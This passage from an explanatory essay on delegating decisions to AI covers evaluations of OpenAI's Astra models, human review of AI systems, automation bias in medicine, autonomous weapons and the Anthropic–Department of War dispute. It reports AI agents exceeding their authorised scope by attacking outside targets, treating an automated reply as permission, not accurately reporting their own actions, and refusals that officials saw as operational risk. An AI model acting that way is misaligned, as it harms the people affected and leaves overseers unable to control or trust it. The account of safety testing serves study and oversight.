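Alice also has to know which problems Bob will face, and how often. Suppose he very occasionally opens a box that loses her 1,000. If this happens more than about once in 800 boxes, it cancels the advantage of his reach. By the zero-failure rule, she would need to watch him handle about 2,400 boxes without such a loss to be 95% confident that it happens less often than once in 800. If the loss were a million, she would need to watch about 2.4 million boxes. A system with wider reach can run into more unfamiliar problems, so this knowledge is hardest to get for the systems whose reach makes them most attractive.

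Alice could learn from experience instead. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she sometimes decide for herself and sometimes delegate, and gradually favour whichever gives better results. In their simulations, this method settled on the right choice as long as the payoffs didn't vary much. In the first box example, they vary a lot. Even if Bob shared Alice's aims, she would need results from about 2,800 boxes of her own and 2,800 of his to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that he does better. A company could collect that many results for sorting invoices but not for buying other companies. Herrmann and colleagues accept that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise.

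Learning from small decisions also works only if Bob behaves the same way in bigger ones and Alice finds out what he really did. The behavior of recent AI agents gives reason to doubt both conditions.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out complex tasks with little human help, even though it had become better at its work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less likely to give up when a task became hard. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it was worse at staying within the limits users set and sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It also didn't always accurately report what it had done, so a user who relied on its reports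 could have learned the wrong lesson from experience.

Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. Jain told the Journal that it is hard to train a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. An agent trained to keep going when something blocks its way may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle to get around.

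The cancellation is good evidence that a model can improve at finishing tasks while getting worse at staying within its authority, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to conclude otherwise. It is much weaker evidence of how large the problem is. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Journal's report didn't name them. OpenAI has since released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports.

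### Conflicting tests of GPT-6 Astra

The evidence on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is more detailed. Before its release, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave it and two older OpenAI models a series of hacking challenges (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). The instructions allowed each model to attack certain machines. Earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. The researchers recorded how often each model then attacked outside software without permission.

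Nobody was in danger, because other AI models simulated the machines, the internet and the people on it. AISI also switched off the OpenAI safeguards meant to block hacking, to see what the model itself would do.

GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack on an outside target in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for the older GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. Astra is also much better at hacking than Sol. On a later AISI test of skill alone, it succeeded in every run it finished, while Sol succeeded in none, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

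The researchers looked for scenarios likely to tempt Astra, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often it exceeds its authority in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative, but some of the increase may come from Astra being better at recognising a simulation. Astra often noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated, apparently more often than the older models did, and sometimes gave this as a reason for going ahead.

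That doesn't fully excuse it, though. Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had described as probably real, and some of the flaws it pointed to did not exist. In one run it dismissed a 64-character string as fake because it counted only 63 characters. AI agents also broke into real systems during tests that year. Help Net Security mentions OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Claude models that got into three organisations' systems during Anthropic's own testing.

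Clearer instructions greatly reduced the attacks. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it carried out a complete attack in 26 of 50 runs. After Souly and colleagues added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. So Astra may often have misjudged what its instructions allowed, which is closer to a failure of accuracy than a difference in aims. It is harder to explain the remaining four attacks this way, or the runs without the added sentence in which Astra concluded that a target was out of scope and attacked it anyway.

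OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. One test, based on what OpenAI had learned from the Hugging Face attack, gave the models difficult or impossible tasks. Without the usual safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for leaving out the independent results, though OpenAI described some of them in the technical document it published alongside.

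Both sets of results could be right, because they come from different situations. AISI modelled many of its scenarios on another incident, in which agents attacked outside targets during AISI's own testing. A model that has learned to avoid one kind of overreach may still commit another, much as KataGo kept losing to new attacks after its developers trained it against the old ones. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

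This is a problem for anyone who wants a single measure of how well aligned a model is, but it fits the argument for delegating one kind of decision at a time. A company that wants help with ordinary coding has some reason to prefer Astra to Sol, because the 54,000 tasks resemble that work. A company running a difficult hacking exercise has conflicting evidence about which model to prefer, and should probably cut off internet access whichever it uses.

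Models from other developers have shown the same problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that most of the models AISI tested took some unsanctioned actions in similar simulations, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so most often. When models held back, some reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, and others that it would be too difficult. The reasons were often mixed, so the researchers treat this breakdown as only indicative. Both kinds of restraint look the same in the results, but a model that holds back only because an attack is difficult may stop holding back once it becomes more skilled, so a weaker model's clean record is poor evidence of how a stronger model will behave.

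In the ten scenarios that tempted it most, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. Every request got the same automated reply, which told Astra to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, Astra treated that reply as permission, sometimes after reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who read and refused the requests might have prevented some of the attacks. But Astra also often attacked without asking, and Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked.

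## Whether human review keeps the advantage or wastes it

GPT-6 Astra often requested permission but received only an automated message in reply. One remedy is *human review*, in which a person must approve a system's decision or can override it. It is a popular compromise between letting a system decide and not using it.

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than she adds. Suppose a doctor checks every answer from the headache program. Of every 1,000 patients with a bleed, the program finds 980 and misses 20. If she catches half of the missed bleeds but wrongly overrules the program on 2% of those it found, she corrects 10 mistakes and adds about 20. Together they miss about 30, as many as the doctors missed before the hospitals had the program.

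In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

where e is the share of cases the system gets wrong, c is the share of those mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of the system's correct answers that she overturns. For a reviewer who corrects half of the mistakes, the limits are:

| Cases the system gets wrong | Correct answers she can overturn before review adds errors |
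|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% |

So the better the system is, the less often the reviewer can wrongly overrule it before her review does more harm than good. She can be less accurate than the system overall, but she has to know when to distrust it.

### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is usually considered small.

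The average hides two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used an AI with the same accuracy in two tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
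| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, the AI was wrong about 27% of the images, and adding people raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, so people must have corrected at least 17/27, or nearly two-thirds, of the AI's mistakes. With the hotel reviews, people introduced more errors than they fixed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review works worst where people are bad at the task, which is also where the case for letting the AI decide alone is strongest.

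The experiments varied widely, and the tasks that researchers choose may not resemble real work. But the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found a similar pattern in newer studies of generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they used AI agents to find and read 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so some of the details may be wrong. Still, the studies hardly overlap with those in the earlier review, so the pattern is unlikely to come from a few odd experiments.

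In the newer studies, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This fits the idea that people lose accuracy by second-guessing a better system, though experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

### Radiologists with a more accurate assistant

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied why experts fail to benefit from good advice. They asked 227 professional radiologists to judge how likely it was that chest X-rays showed certain abnormalities, sometimes with an AI's estimate and sometimes without. Because most of these conditions have no definitive test, they used the combined opinion of five senior chest radiologists as the correct answer. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. The participants had read about its performance and seen 50 examples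 of its work, yet its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average.

The radiologists moved their answers towards the AI's estimates. They did better when the AI gave a confident estimate that nothing was wrong and worse when its estimate was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that together fit this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated its estimate as independent of their own evidence even though both came from the same image.

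The second mistake can be large. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a faint shadow on a scan leads both a radiologist and the AI to put the chance at 40%. Because they are both reacting to the same shadow, their agreement leaves the chance at 40%. It would rise to 80% only if they had reached their estimates from independent evidence. A radiologist who treats the two estimates as independent will diagnose the disease in too many healthy patients.

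*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on how people use AI recommendations, also found that participants gave the AI too little weight. So human review can fail because people rely on the AI too little, as well as because they approve whatever it recommends, which is the usual worry.

### When the advice is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. It can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong answer, or to miss a problem because no alarm went off.

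Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses at Ohio State University. Each participant reviewed ten past patients and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. Some saw an AI's prediction of whether the patient would soon need emergency care, some saw notes highlighting the relevant data, some saw both, and some saw neither.

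In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that, compared with having no AI, participants distinguished emergencies from other patients 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. If participants rated emergencies four points higher than other patients without AI, a 100% fall would mean rating both groups the same, and a 120% fall would mean rating emergencies 0.8 points lower.

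The researchers chose cases to include both very good and very bad predictions, so the study doesn't show how often a hospital's AI would mislead its nurses. If every prediction were either very good or very bad, the AI would still help on average as long as fewer than about a third were very bad. But some of the patients harmed would be ones the nurses would have judged correctly by themselves. The highlighted data did little to protect these patients, even when it contradicted the prediction. The prediction was shown as a solid red bar and "swept everything else away", according to Rayo in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

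Experience helps reviewers resist wrong AI suggestions, but not always enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong this often, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary practice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones, though the study had only nine readers.

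People can also reject good advice, especially after seeing the machine make a mistake. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this *algorithmic aversion*. For example, if the headache program misses one large, obvious bleed, doctors may start overruling it on faint bleeds, which it detects better than they do.

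In ordinary hospital use, it's hard to tell whether reviewers trust a system too much or too little. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking carefully. The rejection rate doesn't show which. If 120 of every 1,000 flags were false, a radiologist who rejected those 120 and one who rejected 120 real clots would both have a rate of 12%.

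Reviewers may also run out of time. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* notes that AI agents can greatly increase the amount of work people have to check. Under Nevada's plan for unemployment claims, for example, a referee would have had only five minutes for each ruling.

### Who gets the blame

A referee in that position could end up in a *moral crumple zone*, taking the blame for a system she barely controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who coined the term, compared this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, notes that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of its nearest human operator.

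The mammogram experiment shows why such blame can be unfair. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time. If a radiologist makes the same mistake in a hospital, punishing her will do little to prevent the next one, because most of her colleagues would probably have made it too. A hospital that can blame her also has less reason to choose a better system, display the advice differently or give her more time.

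*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes a similar criticism of the law. Green examined 41 policy documents that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some left the final decision to a person's discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" oversight. He argues that a superficial check can easily satisfy the first kind, and that most evidence suggests people can't reliably do what the other two require. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they really were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule recommendations to release people, which increases the number in jail.

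Green also objects that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and saw warnings about the program. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if a score may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway, judges have no reason to use it.

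Green would have agencies show that an algorithm is suitable for a decision, and that any planned human review works, before they use it. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. He also thinks that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. That last rule seems too strict. The AI in the bird experiment was worse than people, who had to correct most of its mistakes, yet it helped them raise their accuracy from 81% to 90%. An agency with evidence like that should be able to use such a system, and Green's requirement for evidence would seem to allow it.

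### What a reviewer can add

Reviewers help most when they know something the system doesn't. In the X-ray experiment, giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw, brought their assessments about 4% closer to the senior radiologists' opinion. The judge in the Wisconsin bail experiment also did better than the scoring system would have alone. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the system's errors.

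People may also notice when a system is handling something unfamiliar. The benefits program from the earlier example makes 20 errors in 10,000 decisions on most days but 2,000 on one day in a hundred. Suppose officials review every decision, correct half of the errors and overturn 1% of the correct answers. On the bad day they reduce the errors from 2,000 to about 1,080, but on each ordinary day they raise them from 20 to about 110. Over 100 days, the total rises from 3,980 to about 12,000. Full review would be worthwhile only if the errors on the bad day did far more harm than the others. If the officials noticed the bad day and reviewed every decision on that day but none on the others, the total would fall to about 3,100.

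Review may also not keep doctors skilled enough to take over, as it is supposed to, because a doctor who mostly approves correct answers gets little practice at finding bleeds. Green cites research showing that skills can deteriorate when machines take over parts of a job. Airline pilots sometimes fly by hand to stay in practice, and the hospitals could likewise have doctors read a tenth of the scans without the program. If there are 1,000 bleeds a year, about 100 would be in those scans, and the doctors would miss about 3 of them instead of 2. The hospitals would also see whether the doctors were getting worse.

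### Choosing what people review

A hospital could let the system decide when it is confident and pass the other cases to a doctor, instead of having a person check every decision. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to calculate how well this would work for one type of abnormality. The best arrangement gave nearly every case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist who could see the AI's estimate. Compared with radiologists working alone, it could reduce the harm from wrong decisions and save about half the cost of their time. If missing a disease was very harmful, radiologists still took part in about half the cases. This was a calculation from experimental data, so a hospital would need to try the arrangement before relying on it.

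Passing uncertain cases to people helps only if people judge them better than the program does. Suppose the headache program is uncertain about 100 of the 1,000 bleeds, and would miss 15 of those and 5 of the other 900. If doctors would miss 10 of the uncertain ones, passing them on reduces the total missed from 20 to 15. If those bleeds are so faint that doctors would miss 18, passing them on raises the total to 23. Doctors may also judge scans differently when they know the scans were selected. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change their standards when AI fills their reading list with riskier cases.

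A more serious weakness is that the doctor never sees cases where the program is confident but wrong. A random audit can reveal these mistakes because it selects cases regardless of the program's confidence. If doctors rechecked 5% of the patients the program cleared, they would see only about one of the 20 bleeds it misses each year. The audit would protect few patients directly, but doctors would notice a sudden rise in mistakes much sooner than if nobody checked.

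Appeals also direct attention to cases where errors are more common. In the earlier benefits example, 100 of the program's 1,000 refusals were wrong, so if an official reviewed only refusals, 10% of the decisions she saw would be wrong. If she corrected half of these errors, she could overturn up to 5.6% of the correct refusals before adding more errors than she removed. But many people who are wrongly refused never appeal, and Green points out that they may lack the knowledge or money to do so. Appeals also miss payments that the program should have refused, since the people who receive them won't complain.

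It would be better to let doctors overrule the headache program in only one direction. They would check the patients it was about to send home and could keep any of them for another scan, but they couldn't send home anyone it had flagged. Suppose that each year the program would send home 20 patients with bleeds and 9,000 without. If doctors caught half of the missed bleeds and kept 2% of the patients without one, they would find 10 bleeds and order 180 unnecessary scans. They would add many more errors than they corrected, but an extra scan does far less harm than an untreated bleed. If automation bias led them to catch only a fifth of the missed bleeds, they would find only four and still order 180 unnecessary scans.

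The hospitals can measure how many of the program's mistakes the doctors catch. Ordinary cases would take a long time to show this, with only 20 missed bleeds a year. But the hospitals could secretly mix in 200 old scans in which the program missed a bleed, with someone making sure that no real patient's care was affected. If the doctors caught 100 of them, their true catch rate would probably be between 43% and 57%. Mixing in old scans that the program read correctly would show how often doctors wrongly overrule it.

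## Autonomous weapons: reliability and the cost of falling behind

An army can't estimate the harm from delaying a better system as easily as a hospital can, because that harm depends partly on what the enemy does in the meantime. The enemy also has every reason to look for faults in a new weapon.

An *autonomous weapon*, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Whoever launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone whose pilot chooses every target by remote control is not autonomous in this sense. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

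### Arkin's argument about frightened soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Those laws require an army to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Soldiers sometimes break these laws out of fear, anger or exhaustion. Arkin cites a US Army survey from 2006 in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians, for example by needlessly hitting someone or damaging property.

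Arkin designed software called an "ethical governor" to check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that would break them. He requires autonomous weapons to do better than people, not to be perfect, and he has supported a moratorium on using them until they meet that standard.

His most persuasive point is that a machine need not protect itself. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint guarded by three soldiers. If it carries a bomb, all three will die unless they shoot the driver. If it doesn't, shooting will kill two lost civilians. Soldiers who valued every life equally would shoot once the chance of a bomb passed 40% (0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2), and frightened soldiers might shoot much sooner. A robot guarding the checkpoint alone could let the car come close enough to check for a bomb, since an explosion would destroy only the robot and the car's occupants.

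But a robot that a soldier controls from a kilometre away could wait just as long. Most of the benefit comes from moving the soldier out of danger, not from taking the decision away from her. An army needs some other reason to prefer an autonomous robot to one with a distant operator. For example, she might be too slow, have too many machines to watch or lose contact with them.

### Speed, swarms and rivals

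Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave reasons of this kind in a podcast described in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He imagined the United States having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A human operator might not be able to make out the target by eye. An automatic counterattack, he said, would carry little risk because it would happen in space, against a missile that was already attacking. He also described a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers, and swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles to compete with China's.

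The missile and the laser are the easiest cases for autonomy. Suppose 100 drones attack a base each year and each one that gets through kills two people. Gunners stop 80 of the drones and an automatic laser stops 95, so the laser saves 30 lives a year. Even if it sometimes shot down a friendly helicopter with ten people aboard, it would save lives overall as long as it made fewer than three more such mistakes a year than the gunners. Human crews also shoot down friendly aircraft. In 2003, during the Iraq war, the crew of an American Patriot missile system in Kuwait fired at a British jet that the system had mistaken for a missile, killing both airmen.

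A swarm that hunts people in a town is a much harder case because its targets hide among civilians and many of the people it could kill by mistake pose no threat.

Michael's argument about China implies a different human baseline. If a rival builds swarms, the baseline is how well soldiers would fight against them, which may be much worse than how they fight now. The table gives invented figures for one country's expected deaths, in thousands.

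| | Rival waits | Rival deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| This country waits | 10 | 60 |
| This country deploys early | 5 | 40 |

Whatever the rival does, this country loses fewer people if it deploys early. If the rival faces the same figures, it will deploy early too, and each country will lose 40,000 people instead of the 10,000 it would lose if both waited. Rivalry therefore also gives both countries a reason to agree to wait, provided each can check that the other is complying.

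The argument also depends on the early weapons working. If they often hit the country's own troops, deploying them against a rival that had done the same might lead to 70,000 deaths instead of 40,000, and the country should then wait even though its rival didn't.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms of use always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department used Claude.

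In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" (often reported as "all lawful purposes"). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every contract for AI services include the new term. On 24 February he told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable", but that they had until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

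Anthropic's chief executive refused publicly two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. By contrast, he accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would endanger American troops and civilians. He added that the weapons need guardrails that don't yet exist. Anthropic had offered to help the department make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. He did not specify an acceptable failure rate.

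The department denied that it wanted what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. What it objected to was a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. Michael said that Anthropic had offered him exceptions for missile defence and for a drone swarm, but that he couldn't foresee every use of AI over the next 20 years and needed a partner who wouldn't "wig out in the middle". Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's terms. (Anthropic disputes parts of his account.)

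In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute and writes of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic was also worried about uncertainty, but it feared that Claude would attack the wrong people, while the department feared that Claude would refuse to act when lives depended on it. Making a model more cautious usually makes wrongful attacks less likely and harmful refusals more likely. Arkin's ethical governor would face the same problem, since any real version would sometimes block a lawful attack.

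On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He made it formal on 3 March under two laws. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. In an April order, an appeals court described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude*, 2026).

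Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August the district court in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court added that the department could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that overly constrained AI models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to the law firm Steptoe's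 *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority thought this was enough because it read the second law as covering risks without hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

The evidence of refusals seems weak. The government had relied on one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The district court found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the appeals court's reasoning might also cover a logistics company that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection. But the department's basic worry is reasonable, since a commander can't base plans on software that might refuse a lawful order.

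In practice the department has prevailed so far. The San Francisco court has permanently blocked one designation, but the other lets the department exclude Anthropic from its contracts (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Neither court based its ruling on whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

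### Would a perfectly reliable weapon be acceptable?

Anthropic's objection would disappear if AI became reliable enough and had proper guardrails, but some of its allies in the dispute would still object. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to distinguish civilians from combatants, miss subtle signs of what people intend, and harm some groups more than others because of algorithmic bias. Better systems could fix all of these problems. It also argues that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for what an opaque weapon did, much as it is for automated civil decisions. But Human Rights Watch has also long argued that a machine can't understand the value of a human life and so should never decide to take one, an objection that no test result could answer.

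The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed separate bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and on those that directly target people, with limits on the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). With enough testing, a weapon that targets soldiers might become predictable enough to avoid the first ban, but the second would still apply. A predictable laser that shoots down drones could avoid both.

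*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives a reason to want human judgement even when a system identifies its targets correctly. The law may allow an attack on an enemy soldier when there are good moral reasons to spare him. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell declined to shoot an enemy who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, but a weapon that only checked whether the man was a lawful target would have shot him.

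Wood and Rebera think rules can't capture this kind of judgement, because if they could, engineers would probably have programmed it already. That argument seems hasty, since a system that learns from examples doesn't need written rules and might learn when experienced soldiers hold their fire. Despite their view of rules, Wood and Rebera think armies can use opaque systems responsibly if the people using them have good judgement and know enough about how the systems work.

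The objection in principle must account for Arkin's point about human soldiers. If autonomous weapons killed 50 civilians in a war where soldiers would have killed 100, a ban would lead to 50 more civilian deaths, and letting an angry soldier shoot a civilian instead doesn't obviously respect her dignity. Armies already kill many people whom nobody has considered individually, for example by shelling a position on a map. The gunners at least chose that position and could have decided not to fire. This makes them different from a program, but less different than a judge who has heard the defendant speak.

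### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The department's rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can study an area, decide that using the weapon there would be careful and lawful, and launch it to find its own targets. So when Parnell ruled out weapons "without human involvement", he did not promise that a person would approve every strike.

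The 2023 text also requires realistic testing of hardware and software. A weapon must work as expected against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and its designers must minimise the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. A weapon that can't stay within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases against fast attacks by targeting objects are exempt, which would probably cover Michael's laser if someone were watching it.

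The directive sets no numerical threshold, such as a maximum error rate, a minimum number of tests or a human baseline. One number could hardly suit both a missile interceptor and a swarm, but the directive could require officials to set and record a number for each weapon. Without one, the officials in charge decide what "appropriate" and "minimise" mean.

Human Rights Watch says that Hegseth's January 2026 memo "apparently removed" the directive's requirement for human judgement. The Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as in force in April, and the Secretary must by law tell Congress's defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days. But Congress hasn't made the directive's requirements law, so the department can still rewrite them.

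### The talks in Geneva

An international treaty could reduce the pressure to deploy early by binding rivals at the same time. Countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already covers mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

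The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and in October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. In Geneva, about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions there need consensus, so any of the convention's 128 members can block them.

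The countries that favour a treaty could sign one among themselves elsewhere, but that would do little to influence the military powers that stayed out. Compliance would also be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update might turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one overnight. This weakens the case for relying on an agreement, though some rules are easier to check than others. A ban on exporting weapons sold as fully autonomous, for example, could be checked against contracts and advertisements.

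### What evidence could show that a weapon is reliable

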